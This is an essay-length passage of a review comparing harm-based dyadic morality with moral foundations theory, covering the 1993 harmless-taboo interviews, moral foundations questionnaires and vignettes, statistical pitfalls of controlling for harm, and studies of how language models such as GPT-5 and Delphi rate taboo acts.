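Social class mattered more than country. In Philadelphia, 80% of the low-status adults wanted someone to stop or punish the family who ate their dog, compared with 10% of the students nearby. All the low-status participants there were Black and all the high-status ones white, so we can't tell from the study which aspect of people's backgrounds produced the difference. It does show that psychologists who test only students will tend to find a morality based on harm.

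The "harmless" columns are the most important evidence here. Condemnation hardly changed when the researchers removed everyone who named a victim, but it should have collapsed if people condemned these acts only because they saw one. Children condemned the acts as wrong everywhere far more often than adults did (69% against 39% on comparable stories) but were no more likely to name a victim, which points the same way.

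Haidt and colleagues also compared how well seeing a victim and being bothered by an act predicted whether a person would call it universally wrong. They counted a match when a person saw a victim and condemned the act, or saw none and didn't condemn it, and they counted matches for being bothered in the same way. In the four mostly permissive groups (the students in all three cities and the high-status Philadelphia children), harm matched 66% of the time and being bothered 55%. In seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, being bothered matched 70% of the time and harm 56%. They concluded that feelings predicted moral judgment better than harm did in the condemning groups.

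That conclusion is shakier than it looks, because matching rates depend on how common each answer is. In the condemning groups, people named a victim in about 40% of cases, said they would be bothered in about 67% and called the act wrong everywhere in about 76%. Had these answers been completely unrelated, harm would still have matched condemnation in

$$0.40 \times 0.76 + 0.60 \times 0.24 \approx 45\%$$

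of cases, and being bothered would have matched it in about 59%. Both real figures are around 11 points better than that. So being bothered may have come out ahead mainly because it was nearly as common as condemnation, while naming a victim was rarer. The same arithmetic removes most of harm's lead in the permissive groups.

The study is also weaker evidence for purity in particular than its reputation suggests. Adults appealed to disgust, sin, human dignity or the natural order in only 12% of their explanations, and children in 5%. Such appeals were common only for the chicken story. Low-status adults talked more about respect and duty, or restated the rule. The researchers counted any mention of harm as autonomy, which lowered the purity figure, but purity would not have been the main theme even without that rule. Some people struggled to explain their verdicts. One child who condemned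 the woman for cutting up her flag said hesitantly that it might clog the drain.

Haidt and colleagues took such answers as a sign that people sometimes condemn first and find harm later. In their model, harm and moral judgment influence each other, and feelings are a second source of judgment. This two-way influence anticipates dyadic completion by two decades, but Schein and Gray would not accept that feelings can lead to condemnation without harm.

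A defender of dyadic morality can reply that people may answer no to "Is anyone hurt?" because the story describes no injury, yet still think the act was risky. Stanley and colleagues (2019) tested this and found that the more likely people thought it was that the actors could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged supposedly harmless taboo acts. Drawing participants' attention to harms that might have happened also made their judgments harsher. This is good evidence that imagined harm adds to condemnation of these acts, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

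### The questionnaires and the vignettes

Researchers who study moral foundations now mostly use standard instruments, and the same instruments later became tests for language models.

| Instrument | Length | Task and scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, first half | 15 items | Rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, 0 to 5 | Whether someone betrayed their group (loyalty) |
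| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, second half | 15 items | Disagree or agree with a statement, 0 to 5 | Chastity is an important virtue (purity) |
| Revised questionnaire (MFQ-2), 2023 | 36 items | Rate how well a statement describes you, 1 to 5 | Children should learn loyalty to their country (loyalty) |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes, 2015 | 132 scenarios, 90 recommended | Rate how wrong an act is, 0 to 4 | Someone urinates in a public pool (purity) |

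The original questionnaire measures which principles people endorse. Its creators described the relevance ratings as people's theories about their own moral judgment, and these theories may be wrong. One purity item is the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Someone who agrees with it rejects a purely harm-based morality in principle, but may still see harm in every disgusting act they condemn. Conversely, a student may disagree with the statement and then be appalled by the man with the chicken.

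The questionnaire's items also group together statistically in different ways for religious and non-religious people, for Black and white Americans, and across cultures. The 2023 revision was partly a response to this problem and performs better across countries. It replaces fairness with two separate concerns, equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they have earned), so a fairness score from the old version has no single counterpart in the new one.

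The vignettes come closer to real moral judgment because people rate particular acts. Each one is a sentence of 14 to 17 words that begins "You see". Their designers tried to make each act violate only one foundation. In the care set, for example, they mostly used strangers to avoid involving loyalty, and they left out superiors to avoid involving authority. They also left out flags and churches because people might hold those sacred for reasons other than purity. Every purity vignette involves physical disgust, so a study that uses them tests bodily purity and provides little evidence about judgments of blasphemy or damage to the soul.

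The designers had about 30 people rate each vignette and pick the main reason the act was wrong from a list with one option for each foundation. They kept a vignette only if at least 60% chose the intended reason and fewer than 20% chose any other single reason. Then 416 people rated all 132 remaining vignettes, and the designers used factor analysis to find groups of vignettes that people tended to rate alike. Loyalty, authority, purity, fairness and liberty each formed a group, while care split into emotional and physical harm. A model with eight groups fitted the ratings better than simpler models.

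This is decent evidence for the weak reading of moral foundations theory, because the groups would not have appeared if people differed only in how harshly they judge everything. But the procedure makes the concerns look more separate than they may be. Participants could choose only one main reason, so we can't tell how many of those who picked "degrading" also saw harm. The 90 recommended vignettes are also the ones that grouped most cleanly. Among the others, a vignette about eating a dead pet dog also belonged weakly to the physical harm group, which contains most of the vignettes about cruelty to animals.

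The set also includes control items that break social norms without being immoral, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, lifting weights in business clothes or wearing a large sun hat indoors. People rated these 0.2 for wrongness on average, while the averages for the foundations ran from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for purity. So being a bit odd isn't enough to make an act seem wrong. But the controls are much less odd than eating pizza off a corpse, and they aren't disgusting, so they can't rule out that extreme weirdness contributes to some of the higher ratings.

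### Whether purity is a single thing

*Impure, or Just Weird?* (Gray and Keeney, 2015) criticizes earlier research on purity mainly for using weird scenarios. Psychologists had reported that people think about purity differently from harm, but they had typically compared familiar and serious harms, such as assault, with bizarre and relatively mild impurities. Any difference might therefore come from how strange or severe the scenarios were, a problem Gray and Keeney called scenario sampling bias. The criticism is fair for studies that compare sex with a chicken to murder. The point about severity doesn't apply to the vignettes, because their purity violations have the highest average wrongness of any foundation.

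Graham replied in a comment, *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment*. Gray and Keeney answered that they had disconfirmed moral foundations theory "on its own terms", because they had used its scenarios and definitions and found no distinct patterns of thought or emotion for harm and purity. Schein and Gray repeated the claim in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 post on the SPSP blog. Haidt, Graham and Ditto are right that the lack of distinct patterns counts only against Fodor's isolated modules. Still, if weirdness explains a difference between purity and harm, that difference can't support even the weak reading.

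Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2023), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, asked what psychologists mean by "purity". Only 3 articles in moral psychology had the word in the title or abstract between 1990 and 2004, and 215 did in the following 15 years. The researchers counted about nine understandings of the term, from respecting God to not eating gross things. Psychologists have applied it to selling one's soul, pouring urine over oneself, keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing clothes that don't match.

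They argue that these share only the fact that none is an obvious case of one person hurting another. A category defined by what it lacks will contain almost anything, as "things that are not cats" does, and it can't have a mechanism of its own. They accept that purity matters in moral rhetoric and find the evidence on cultural variation ambiguous. But they see little evidence that purity is a coherent concept, and no good evidence that it has a distinct mechanism. In their view, purity talk rests on what a culture believes to be harmful. Their account of the history of taboos makes this somewhat plausible, since taboos often came with a threat. In Samoa, for example, people thought the high priest could kill a tree by glancing at it.

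The argument works well against a single "purity" score that mixes chastity, piety and hygiene, but less well against the narrower claim that people have a separate sensitivity to bodily degradation, because 14 of the 17 purity vignettes did group together. The critics' own theory, dyadic morality, is open to a similar objection, since it counts damage to bodies, feelings, souls and societies as harm, which is at least as mixed a collection. Gray and colleagues can answer that these all share the structure of an agent damaging a patient, but then they need to show that people perceive that structure in each case.

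### Differences that weirdness may not explain

Intent reportedly matters less when people judge purity violations than when they judge harms. This is particularly hard for dyadic morality to explain because the theory defines harm as the work of an intentional agent. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When Ignorance Is No Excuse*, compared harms with violations such as incest. People were more lenient toward someone who hurt another person by accident than toward someone who slept with a sibling without knowing it. They also condemned a failed attempt to hurt someone more than a failed attempt at incest. A formula that multiplies intent by vulnerability and causality would give accidental incest a very low score. Chakroff and Young (2015) describe a broader pattern, in which people take less account of context when condemning impure acts than harmful ones.

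Incest is weird as well as impure, so Gray and Keeney's objection applies here. Chakroff, Russell and colleagues (2017) tried to address it. They found that people expect someone who has done something impure to go on to do harm, but don't expect someone who has done harm to go on to do something impure. Differences in how wrong or weird the acts seemed did not explain this asymmetry, and neither did the perceived harmfulness of the impure acts. The result shows that people treat the two kinds of act differently for reasons other than weirdness, but it also sets harm apart, because people expect it of every wrongdoer.

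Quantity may also matter less in judgments of purity violations than in judgments of harm. Rottman and Young (2019) varied how often someone committed a violation and how large it was. This changed judgments of violence and mistreatment a great deal but judgments of sacrilege and deviant sex relatively little. On this pattern, people would judge hitting someone ten times to be much worse than hitting them once, but would judge a small desecration to be nearly as bad as a large one.

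In a master's paper at the University of Minnesota Duluth, *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, Boots (2025) used this pattern to test the two theories against each other. If quantity doesn't affect purity judgments only because the acts are weird, then it shouldn't affect judgments of weird harms either. Boots had 314 people judge ordinary harms, weird harms and purity violations, each in a small and a large version. They judged the large version worse for both kinds of harm, but not for purity violations. This is the most direct answer so far to the complaint about weirdness, and it favors separate mechanisms. A defender of dyadic morality could still say that a larger impurity doesn't seem to do more damage than a small one, so someone who judges by harm would ignore its size too. Testing that would require ratings of perceived harm for each version.

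Suicide is a useful case because it is serious but not bizarre. Rottman, Kelemen and Young gave American adults obituaries of people who had died by suicide or homicide. Perceived harm predicted how wrong they thought the homicides were but not how wrong they thought the suicides were. Those who condemned suicide tended to believe that it tainted the dead person's soul, and to feel more disgust. Gray disputed this interpretation, and the three researchers defended it in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide* (2014). Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a tainted soul is impure under one theory and harmed under the other, and ratings of "taint" cannot settle which description is correct.

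Brain imaging offers evidence that doesn't depend on what people report. *Moral Foundations Elicit Shared and Dissociable Cortical Activation* (Hopp et al., 2023) describes brain scans of 64 people as they judged the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Compared with breaches of ordinary norms, violations of the foundations engaged regions that people use to think about other minds, which is roughly what dyadic morality would predict. But a statistical classifier could also tell the foundations apart by their patterns of activity across the cortex. This fits the weak reading of moral foundations theory better than the strong one. However, the patterns may differ simply because stories about corpses, bosses and football teams are about different things.

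Most of this literature is about purity. The evidence that loyalty and authority are separate concerns comes much more from questionnaires, the grouping of the vignettes and the scans, with few experiments like those on intent or quantity. One recent result does show that people's answers about binding and individualizing concerns measure different things. In the first study of *Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (2026), with 299 participants, people who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity were more supportive of revenge, while those who cared more about harm and fairness were less supportive. A general tendency to care about morality, or to judge harshly, could not produce correlations in opposite directions. They could still arise if people who value loyalty notice different victims, such as the family or group that someone has wronged.

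### Recent evidence for harm

*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* examined that last possibility by measuring how vulnerable people assume various targets to be. The targets fell into four clusters: the environment, marginalized groups, the powerful and the divine. Liberals divided groups more sharply into vulnerable and invulnerable than conservatives did. PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* reports that conservatives considered the powerful and the divine much easier to harm than liberals did. Assumptions about vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did, and changing these assumptions experimentally changed people's moral evaluations.

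The experimental part is strong evidence that beliefs about vulnerability affect moral judgment. The comparison with the foundations is harder to interpret. A belief about how vulnerable immigrants are is very close in content to a judgment about immigration, while a concern for loyalty is much more general, so the more specific measure should predict better on almost any theory. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) extends the harm account to smoking and exercise. It links their moralization, which a moral foundations theorist might have attributed to bodily purity, to the suffering that people think poor health causes.

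Some supporters of dyadic morality have given feelings a larger role. Their affective harm account holds that perceived harm and bodily feelings are intertwined and that both feed into moral judgment. To test it, they gave healthy young adults either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal, and asked them about everyday wrongs such as lying and unusual ones such as sex with a corpse. Perceived harm predicted condemnation in every kind of scenario. Feelings also predicted it, and were especially important for the unusual purity cases. This account is fairly close to the model Haidt and colleagues drew in 1993, although a general response to arousal is not a foundation devoted to purity.

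## What it means for moral judgment to reduce to harm

The affective harm account gives feelings a role in condemnation and still counts as a harm-based theory, so it isn't obvious what "morality reduces to harm" rules out. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) read an early statement of dyadic morality as implying that no act can offend morally unless someone perceives suffering in it. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes intuitive perceptions of harm as driving judgments of right and wrong, which is a claim about causes. It helps to separate four claims:

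- The coverage claim is that people see harm in every act they judge wrong.
- The prediction claim is that once we know how harmful an act seems to someone, knowing what kind of violation it is doesn't help to predict how wrong it seems.
- The causal claim is that changing any feature of an act changes how wrong it seems only by changing how harmful it seems.
- The representation claim is that the mind or network doing the judging holds different kinds of wrong as a single quantity of harm.

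A few invented judges show how these come apart.

| Invented judge | Coverage | Prediction | Causal | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns out of disgust, pity or group pride, then gives each act a harm rating equal to its wrongness | True | True | False | False |
| Sees a little harm in every wrong, but doubles the wrongness of impure acts | True | False | False | False |
| Gives every act, even taking the bus, two points of wrongness plus its harm | False | True | True | True |
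| Tracks damage to bodies and damage to souls separately, and lets each add equally to the verdict | True | True | True | False |

### What would confirm or refute each claim

Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, state most clearly the coverage claim that anyone who judges an act immoral will also perceive harm. They distinguish this claim from a definition of "immoral" as "harmful". If the two words meant the same thing, no survey could test whether immorality and harm go together. A type of act that people consistently condemn but sincerely rate as harmless would refute the claim as they state it. A wide search across acts and cultures that found no such type would support it.

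So far, the evidence is mixed on whether people condemn acts they believe are harmless. Many participants in the 1993 study of harmless taboos condemned acts after saying that nobody was hurt. But when Royzman and colleagues (2015) asked people how believable it was that sex between two siblings would have no bad consequences, participants rejected the premise, even when interviewers argued with them. People who condemn an act without believing it is harmless aren't counterexamples to the view that moral judgment reduces to harm.

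Coverage is also a weak claim, because a harm rating of 2 out of 7 satisfies it. A judge could see a little harm in every act it condemns and still condemn them mostly for other reasons. Coverage might also hold for only some judges. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups of people who call something wrong only when they perceive harm, and language models could differ from one another in the same way.

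In symbols, the prediction claim is

$$E[W \mid H, K] = E[W \mid H]$$

where $W$ is the wrongness rating, $H$ is perceived harm and $K$ is the kind of violation. If a betrayal and a desecration seem equally harmful, they should on average seem equally wrong. A large and repeatable gap between them would refute the claim, provided the harm ratings were good.

Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, found that impurity helped predict how wrong people judged an act to be, even after accounting for harm. In one study, 206 Americans judged ten violations, two for each moral foundation, and rated each for harm, injustice, impurity, disloyalty and disrespect. To keep harm separate from injustice, the researchers asked only whether the act caused pain or reduced someone's well-being. With all five ratings in the model, each extra point of injustice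 went with 0.47 extra points of wrongness, compared with 0.39 for impurity and 0.16 for harm. Disloyalty and disrespect added almost nothing overall, although each helped predict wrongness for the stories about it. The results were similar in a second American sample.

This is fairly strong evidence against the prediction claim if harm means pain and lost well-being. But in dyadic morality, harm is by definition caused by an intentional agent, and ratings of whether an act was selfish or unfair probably reflect some of that intent. Schein and Gray could therefore argue that their theory explains part of the injustice effect. The impurity effect is harder for them to explain this way. People also approve of some deliberate harm, as Piazza and colleagues stress in a post for SPSP. This doesn't count against any of the four claims, because none of them requires that harm always be enough to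 make an act wrong.

Even a perfect prediction would leave the causal claim open, because harm ratings might follow from the verdict. Varshney draws the causal claim as a diagram in which wrongness has only two named inputs, the agent's intentionality and the patient's suffering:

$$W = f_W(A, S, U_W)$$

$U_W$ stands for every influence that the diagram leaves out. The causal claim requires that these influences not include impurity, disloyalty or disrespect. Experiments would support the claim if changing these features altered wrongness only alongside a matching change in perceived harm, and would refute it if wrongness changed while perceived harm stayed the same.

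The causal claim can be true while the prediction claim fails. For example, impure acts might usually seem less harmful than cruel ones, and harsh people might see more harm in everything and also give higher wrongness ratings. Anyone who rates an impure act 5 for harm would then probably be harsh, whereas many gentle people would rate a cruel act 5. Among acts with equal harm ratings, the impure ones would get higher wrongness ratings because harsher people rated them.

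The representation claim concerns what happens inside the judge, so it is easier to test in a language model than in a person. It would be supported if a single direction in the activations tracked the wrongness of cruelty, treason and desecration alike, and if removing that direction weakened the condemnation of all three. If removing it left the condemnation of desecration intact, that would count against the claim. Even if the representation claim is true, the causal claim could be false, because a model could represent all wrongs as one quantity and still have learned in post-training to condemn certain topics regardless of that quantity.

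Simpler measurements can mislead in either direction. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a weighted sum of a model's activations, especially in its middle layers, could identify the moral foundation a text concerned. That doesn't refute the representation claim, since any competent model has to keep track of what a text is about. Overlap between directions doesn't confirm the claim either, since two directions can overlap even when neither concept reduces to the other. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) scored sentences along a morality direction and a grammar direction in Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The two sets of scores correlated at up to 0.75, although people's ratings of the same sentences for morality and grammar were practically unrelated.

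### Why ranking care first is a different matter

The fact that a judge thinks cruelty is the worst kind of wrong doesn't establish any of the four claims. Suppose a judge computes an act's wrongness as three times its cruelty plus its impurity. Cruelty has the most weight, but the judge still condemns a harmless desecration because it is impure, so all four claims are false of this judge.

Someone who judges purely by harm may think treason worse than beating a dog, because treason can get thousands of people killed. So making a language model choose the worse of two acts can show its priorities, but it provides very little evidence of whether the model objects to anything besides harm.

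### Could any rating count against the theory?

Critics worry that dyadic morality has become impossible to refute. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Harm is whatever the person judging perceives as harm, so a researcher can't declare an act harmless.
2. The victim can be anything that this person regards as vulnerable, including a soul, a nation or the social order.
3. Judging an act wrong makes it look more harmful.
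4. If someone condemns an act but rates it harmless, a defender can say that the rating came from effortful reasoning and that the person's gut reaction was to see harm.
5. Therefore no pattern of harm and wrongness ratings can count against the theory.

Schein and Gray openly accept the first two premises. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues observe that this lets participants define harm instead of researchers, which protects the theory from many earlier counterexamples. Haidt, Graham and Ditto complain in their SPSP reply that harm now includes any kind of offense, whether personal, institutional or spiritual. Both camps accept that condemning an act makes it look more harmful.

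But these premises show only that agreement between harm and wrongness ratings is weak evidence for the theory, and disagreement could still refute it. Defining harm as whatever the judge perceives as harmful even makes the theory easier to refute in one respect, because a participant who says "I see no harm in this, and it's wrong" is then the authority on whether there was harm.

The objection depends on the fourth premise, that defenders may discount such answers. Schein and Gray treat unhurried answers as less informative than quick ones. But they criticize researchers for overruling participants who see harm in supposedly harmless stories, and compare this to insisting that a story is objectively sad when it saddens nobody. They can't reasonably accept participants' reports of harm while dismissing their reports of harmlessness. A fair solution would be to choose a measure in advance,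 such as harm ratings under time pressure, and accept the result either way. If a language model with its reasoning switched off rates an act 6 for wrongness and 1 for harm, defenders can't attribute the low harm rating to deliberation.

Schein and Gray say their theory would be false if intuitive perceptions of harm had no causal link to intuitive judgments of immorality once researchers controlled for norms and feelings. This is a real test, but it is not very useful here because moral foundations theory also predicts that link. The dispute is over whether anything besides harm also affects judgments of immorality.

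Defenders have a better reply: researchers can measure and manipulate perceived harm separately from any verdict. Research on whom liberals and conservatives see as vulnerable did both. According to the abstract quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Who is a victim?* (2026), assumptions about vulnerability predict moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behavior. It is less likely that a verdict produced the whole pattern, because people can rate how easily a river can be damaged without rating any act, and a donation is a behavior rather than a rating.

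This reply answers the charge that the theory is untestable. When researchers change how vulnerable a target seems and moral evaluations then change too, the result can't be explained by people seeing harm in an act because they already judged it wrong, since the change in vulnerability came first. The reply doesn't show that harm is the only cause, because researchers would have to vary impurity or disloyalty while holding perceived harm constant to show that.

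It is also hard to change one perception at a time. Varshney concludes that typecasting rules out standard causal interventions on intentionality, since they would also change how vulnerable the person seems. Similarly, persuading people that a soul can be stained might make an act seem both more harmful and more degrading. The reply supports the coverage claim least. Feedback could lead people to see some harm in every act they condemn, so the coverage claim could be true even if moral foundations theory were right about the source of the condemnation.

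### A small purity effect in a regression

Many tests of the prediction claim use regression or partial correlation, which measures how closely two ratings go together once a third is held constant. Suppose that, across many acts, wrongness correlates 0.8 with harm and 0.7 with impurity, and that harm correlates 0.8 with impurity. The partial correlation between wrongness and impurity, controlling for harm, is

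$$r_{WI \cdot H} = \frac{r_{WI} - r_{WH}\,r_{HI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{WH}^2)(1-r_{HI}^2)}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.64}{0.36} \approx 0.17$$

Swapping the roles of harm and impurity gives

$$r_{WH \cdot I} = \frac{0.80 - 0.56}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.36}} \approx 0.56$$

Harm is the better predictor. It alone accounts for 64% of the variation in wrongness, and adding impurity raises this to 65%. But the 0.17 would be statistically significant with about 140 independent observations, so a researcher might report that purity matters in addition to harm.

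That conclusion assumes that the harm ratings measure perceived harm perfectly. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that reflects real differences rather than noise. If the harm ratings have a reliability of 0.9, which is high for psychology, both of harm's correlations are too low, and dividing each by $\sqrt{0.9}$ corrects them. The leftover effect of impurity becomes

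$$\frac{0.70 - 0.64/0.9}{1 - 0.64/0.9} \approx -0.04$$

A little noise in the harm ratings was enough to create the whole purity effect. Noise in the ratings of impurity or wrongness could change the size of that effect but not its sign.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days, so controlling for temperature should remove the correlation between them, and it did in their simulation of 120 days. When they replaced the thermometer readings with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. A spurious effect appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

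Larger samples make this worse. Noise leaves a small effect behind, and the more data there are, the more confidently a test will detect it. This matters for research on language models, where thousands of extra ratings cost very little. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities, which for the invented correlations gives the following:

| Assumed reliability of harm ratings | Leftover correlation of impurity with wrongness |
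|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | −0.04 |
| 0.85 | −0.21 |
| 0.80 | −0.50 |

The bottom row would mean that, among equally harmful acts, impure ones seem much less wrong. That is hard to believe, so with these correlations the true reliability is probably higher than that row assumes. But the estimated effect of impurity changes sign at a reliability of about 0.91, and few studies measure reliability precisely enough to show whether it is above or below that value.

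A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still have a reliability below 1, because its answer may depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with harm. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen, 2026) reports on 129,156 judgments that four models made about everyday dilemmas. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Researchers would do better to estimate reliability from several wordings of the same story than from repeated runs of one wording.

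A small leftover may still reflect a real purity effect, because feedback from wrongness to harm works in the opposite direction and can hide part of that effect. For example, if feedback raised both of harm's correlations from 0.7 to 0.8, it would reduce the leftover from 0.41 to 0.17. A small positive leftover is therefore compatible with either no purity effect or a substantial one.

### A design that crosses harm with impurity

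The regression goes wrong mainly because harmful acts also tend to seem impure. An experimenter can avoid this by writing stories in which harm and impurity vary independently. For example, a story might describe a man who secretly adds something to his roommate's soup, which the roommate eats without ever finding out.

| | Clean | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Boiled rainwater | Boiled toilet water |
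| Harmful | Rainwater containing cleaning fluid, which makes him ill for two days | Unboiled toilet water, which makes him ill for two days |

The experimenter assigns harm and impurity to the stories, so a verdict can't have caused either feature. The two are also uncorrelated across the stories, so noise in the measurement of one no longer shows up as an effect of the other. A full study would need dozens of such sets of stories, covering other kinds of harm and impurity.

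The stories should also be equally weird, or the toilet water might seem worse just because it is odder. Schein and Gray argue that researchers must control for how immoral acts are before comparing kinds of immorality, so some sets should pair an act that is harmful but not impure with one that is impure but harmless, and that a pilot group found equally wrong. According to dyadic morality, the two should also seem about equally harmful.

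The study still needs harm ratings to show how much of the impurity effect perceived harm could explain. Suppose making the soup harmful raises its harm and wrongness ratings by 4 points each, while toilet water raises harm by 1 point and wrongness by 3. If the relation between the two ratings is roughly linear, perceived harm can account for only about 1 of those 3 points, which would count against the causal claim. If toilet water instead raised wrongness by only 1 point, the result would support the claim.

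A rise of 3 points in both harm and wrongness ratings would be harder to interpret. The toilet water might seem wrong because it seems harmful, or the harm ratings might just reflect how wrong it seems. Adding harmful acts that most people approve of, such as a painful operation that saves a patient's life, would help distinguish these explanations. If a judge rates the operation as painful and damaging but not wrong, its harm ratings reflect more than its moral verdict.

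A researcher testing a language model should ask for harm and wrongness ratings in separate conversations, so that neither rating influences the other. Even then, the model could make a moral judgment about the act while working out how harmful it is.

Cho and colleagues' results suggest this is a serious risk. They took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each one with four levels of grammatical error. Separate groups of people rated the sentences for morality and for grammar, and the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). For Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46, even though it was asked about each quality separately. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and that of one about funding clean water 9.29. The closed commercial models didn't show this effect for grammar, but some did when asked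 about the price of an object mentioned in passing.

A study that crosses harm with impurity should therefore include a rating that morality should not affect, such as grammar. If the grammar rating falls when the water comes from a toilet, some of the rise in the harm rating may be the same kind of spillover. Cho and colleagues also checked whether unusual wording explained their result, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The correlation was still 0.40 among sentences matched for perplexity. The same check would be worth running on the soup stories, but people would still have to rate how weird each act is, because an ordinary sentence can describe a very strange act.

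## Harmless wrongs and harm ratings in language models

Researchers have now also tested language models with the story of the family and their dog. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presented harmless taboos to GPT-4o, which answers straight away, and to o1-preview and GPT-5, which can reason first. According to its abstract, the models judged the acts much as typical human participants did, but condemned them slightly less and were slightly less inclined to say that someone should prevent them.

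The models' ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted how wrong they judged it to be, but their ratings of its harmfulness did not. The researchers treat this "botherness" as an analogue of an emotional reaction and conclude that models reproduce the structure of human moral intuition. The groups that condemned the acts in the 1993 interviews showed a similar pattern.

It isn't clear what a botherness rating from a model measures. A person who hears about the man and the chicken can notice whether they feel queasy, but there's no good reason to assume that a model has such a feeling to report. In ordinary English, "that bothers me" is also often a mild way of saying "that's wrong". If a model treats the two phrases as near-synonyms, botherness will predict wrongness very well without explaining why the model condemns the act. Harm ratings have the same problem, since they may also just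 restate the judgment that the act is wrong. One check would be to ask about things that are unpleasant but not immoral, such as a car alarm or a bad smell. If botherness ratings measure something other than wrongness, they should be high for these while the wrongness ratings stay low.

The researchers also conclude that this structure can emerge "from linguistic data alone". That doesn't follow from testing these three models, because OpenAI had post-trained all of them. To support the conclusion, the researchers would need to compare these models with base models.

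Whether a model reasons before answering may also matter. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* compared quick, intuitive answers with reasoned ones on taboo dilemmas, among other cases. Models that didn't reason were closer to human intuitions, while reasoning models tended to favor choices based on consequences or rules. A model that judges only by consequences should be lenient toward an act that hurts nobody. GPT-4o and o1-preview could therefore respond to the family for different reasons, and pooling their results might not describe either model accurately.

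### GPT-5 helps with acts it condemns

The second half of the dead-dog study tested what GPT-5 does when it acts on a user's behalf. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often complied when a user directly asked for help with them. In a control scenario where the user had an openly malicious aim, it always refused.

GPT-5's refusals fit the view that it judges by harm alone much better than its ratings do. But a refusal reflects a policy about when to help as well as a moral judgment. Developers train models to turn down requests that would help someone do damage, and they have little reason to train them to withhold recipes for cooking dead pets. People also help with things they disapprove of, as when a vegetarian waiter serves meat. The control scenario differed from the taboos in malice as well as in likely harm, so the refusals don't show which of the two GPT-5 responded to.

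The finding means that researchers cannot measure moral condemnation by counting refusals. GPT-5 condemns harmless taboos every time someone asks for its opinion, but a researcher who counted refusals would conclude that it has no objection to them.

### Delphi condemned taboos and also ketchup on salad

Condemning a taboo isn't enough to show a concern with purity, as the older model Delphi illustrates. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, was an attempt to teach a model right and wrong by training it on 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. It labelled any act a user typed in as good, bad or discretionary.

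In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi the five taboo stories from the 1993 study. They expected it to judge the acts acceptable, because its questionnaire answers had put individual rights and welfare first. Delphi called all five acts wrong. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that it had learned to treat degradation or disrespect as wrong, which its questionnaire answers hadn't shown.

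Fraser and colleagues also tried the 16 control items from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which describe odd but innocent behavior, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People hardly object to these acts, but Delphi called 11 of them wrong, including that one, and gave none of the 16 its neutral label for matters of taste.

Suppose Delphi simply called any strange act wrong 11 times out of 16. The chance that it would condemn all five taboo stories would then be

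$$\left(\frac{11}{16}\right)^5 \approx 0.15$$

which is too high to rule out that explanation. The five verdicts therefore provide almost no evidence of a purity concern, and they don't show a concern with harm either.

Delphi's answers also depended heavily on wording. For example, it rejected both the claim that following a society's traditions always keeps an action from being wrong and the claim that a traditional action may be wrong, although at least one of them must be true. Delphi was small and specialized by today's standards, and current chatbots are unlikely to condemn ketchup. But any claim that a model condemns taboos out of concern for purity needs the same control, and preferably a second set of acts that are disgusting but morally acceptable, such as cleaning up after a sick child.

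### Harm and condemnation rise together

A newer study, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), found the close relation between harm and condemnation that was missing from the dead-dog results. It tested publicly downloadable models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Their scenarios covered harm, fairness and purity. Some resembled the Moral Foundations Vignettes, some came from an experiment in which Wheatley and Haidt (2005) used hypnosis to induce disgust, and others described temptations to be dishonest. One was a short version of the dog story.

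Each prompt contained one scenario and one statement, and the model had to choose an answer from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). The statements concerned the act's wrongness, whether it deserved punishment, its harm, its consequences, and whether the model would do the same. Tak and colleagues asked everything twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, and then combined the answers:

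$$\text{condemnation} = \frac{\text{wrongness} + \text{punishment}}{2}$$

$$\text{appraised harm} = \frac{\text{harm} + \text{consequences}}{2}$$

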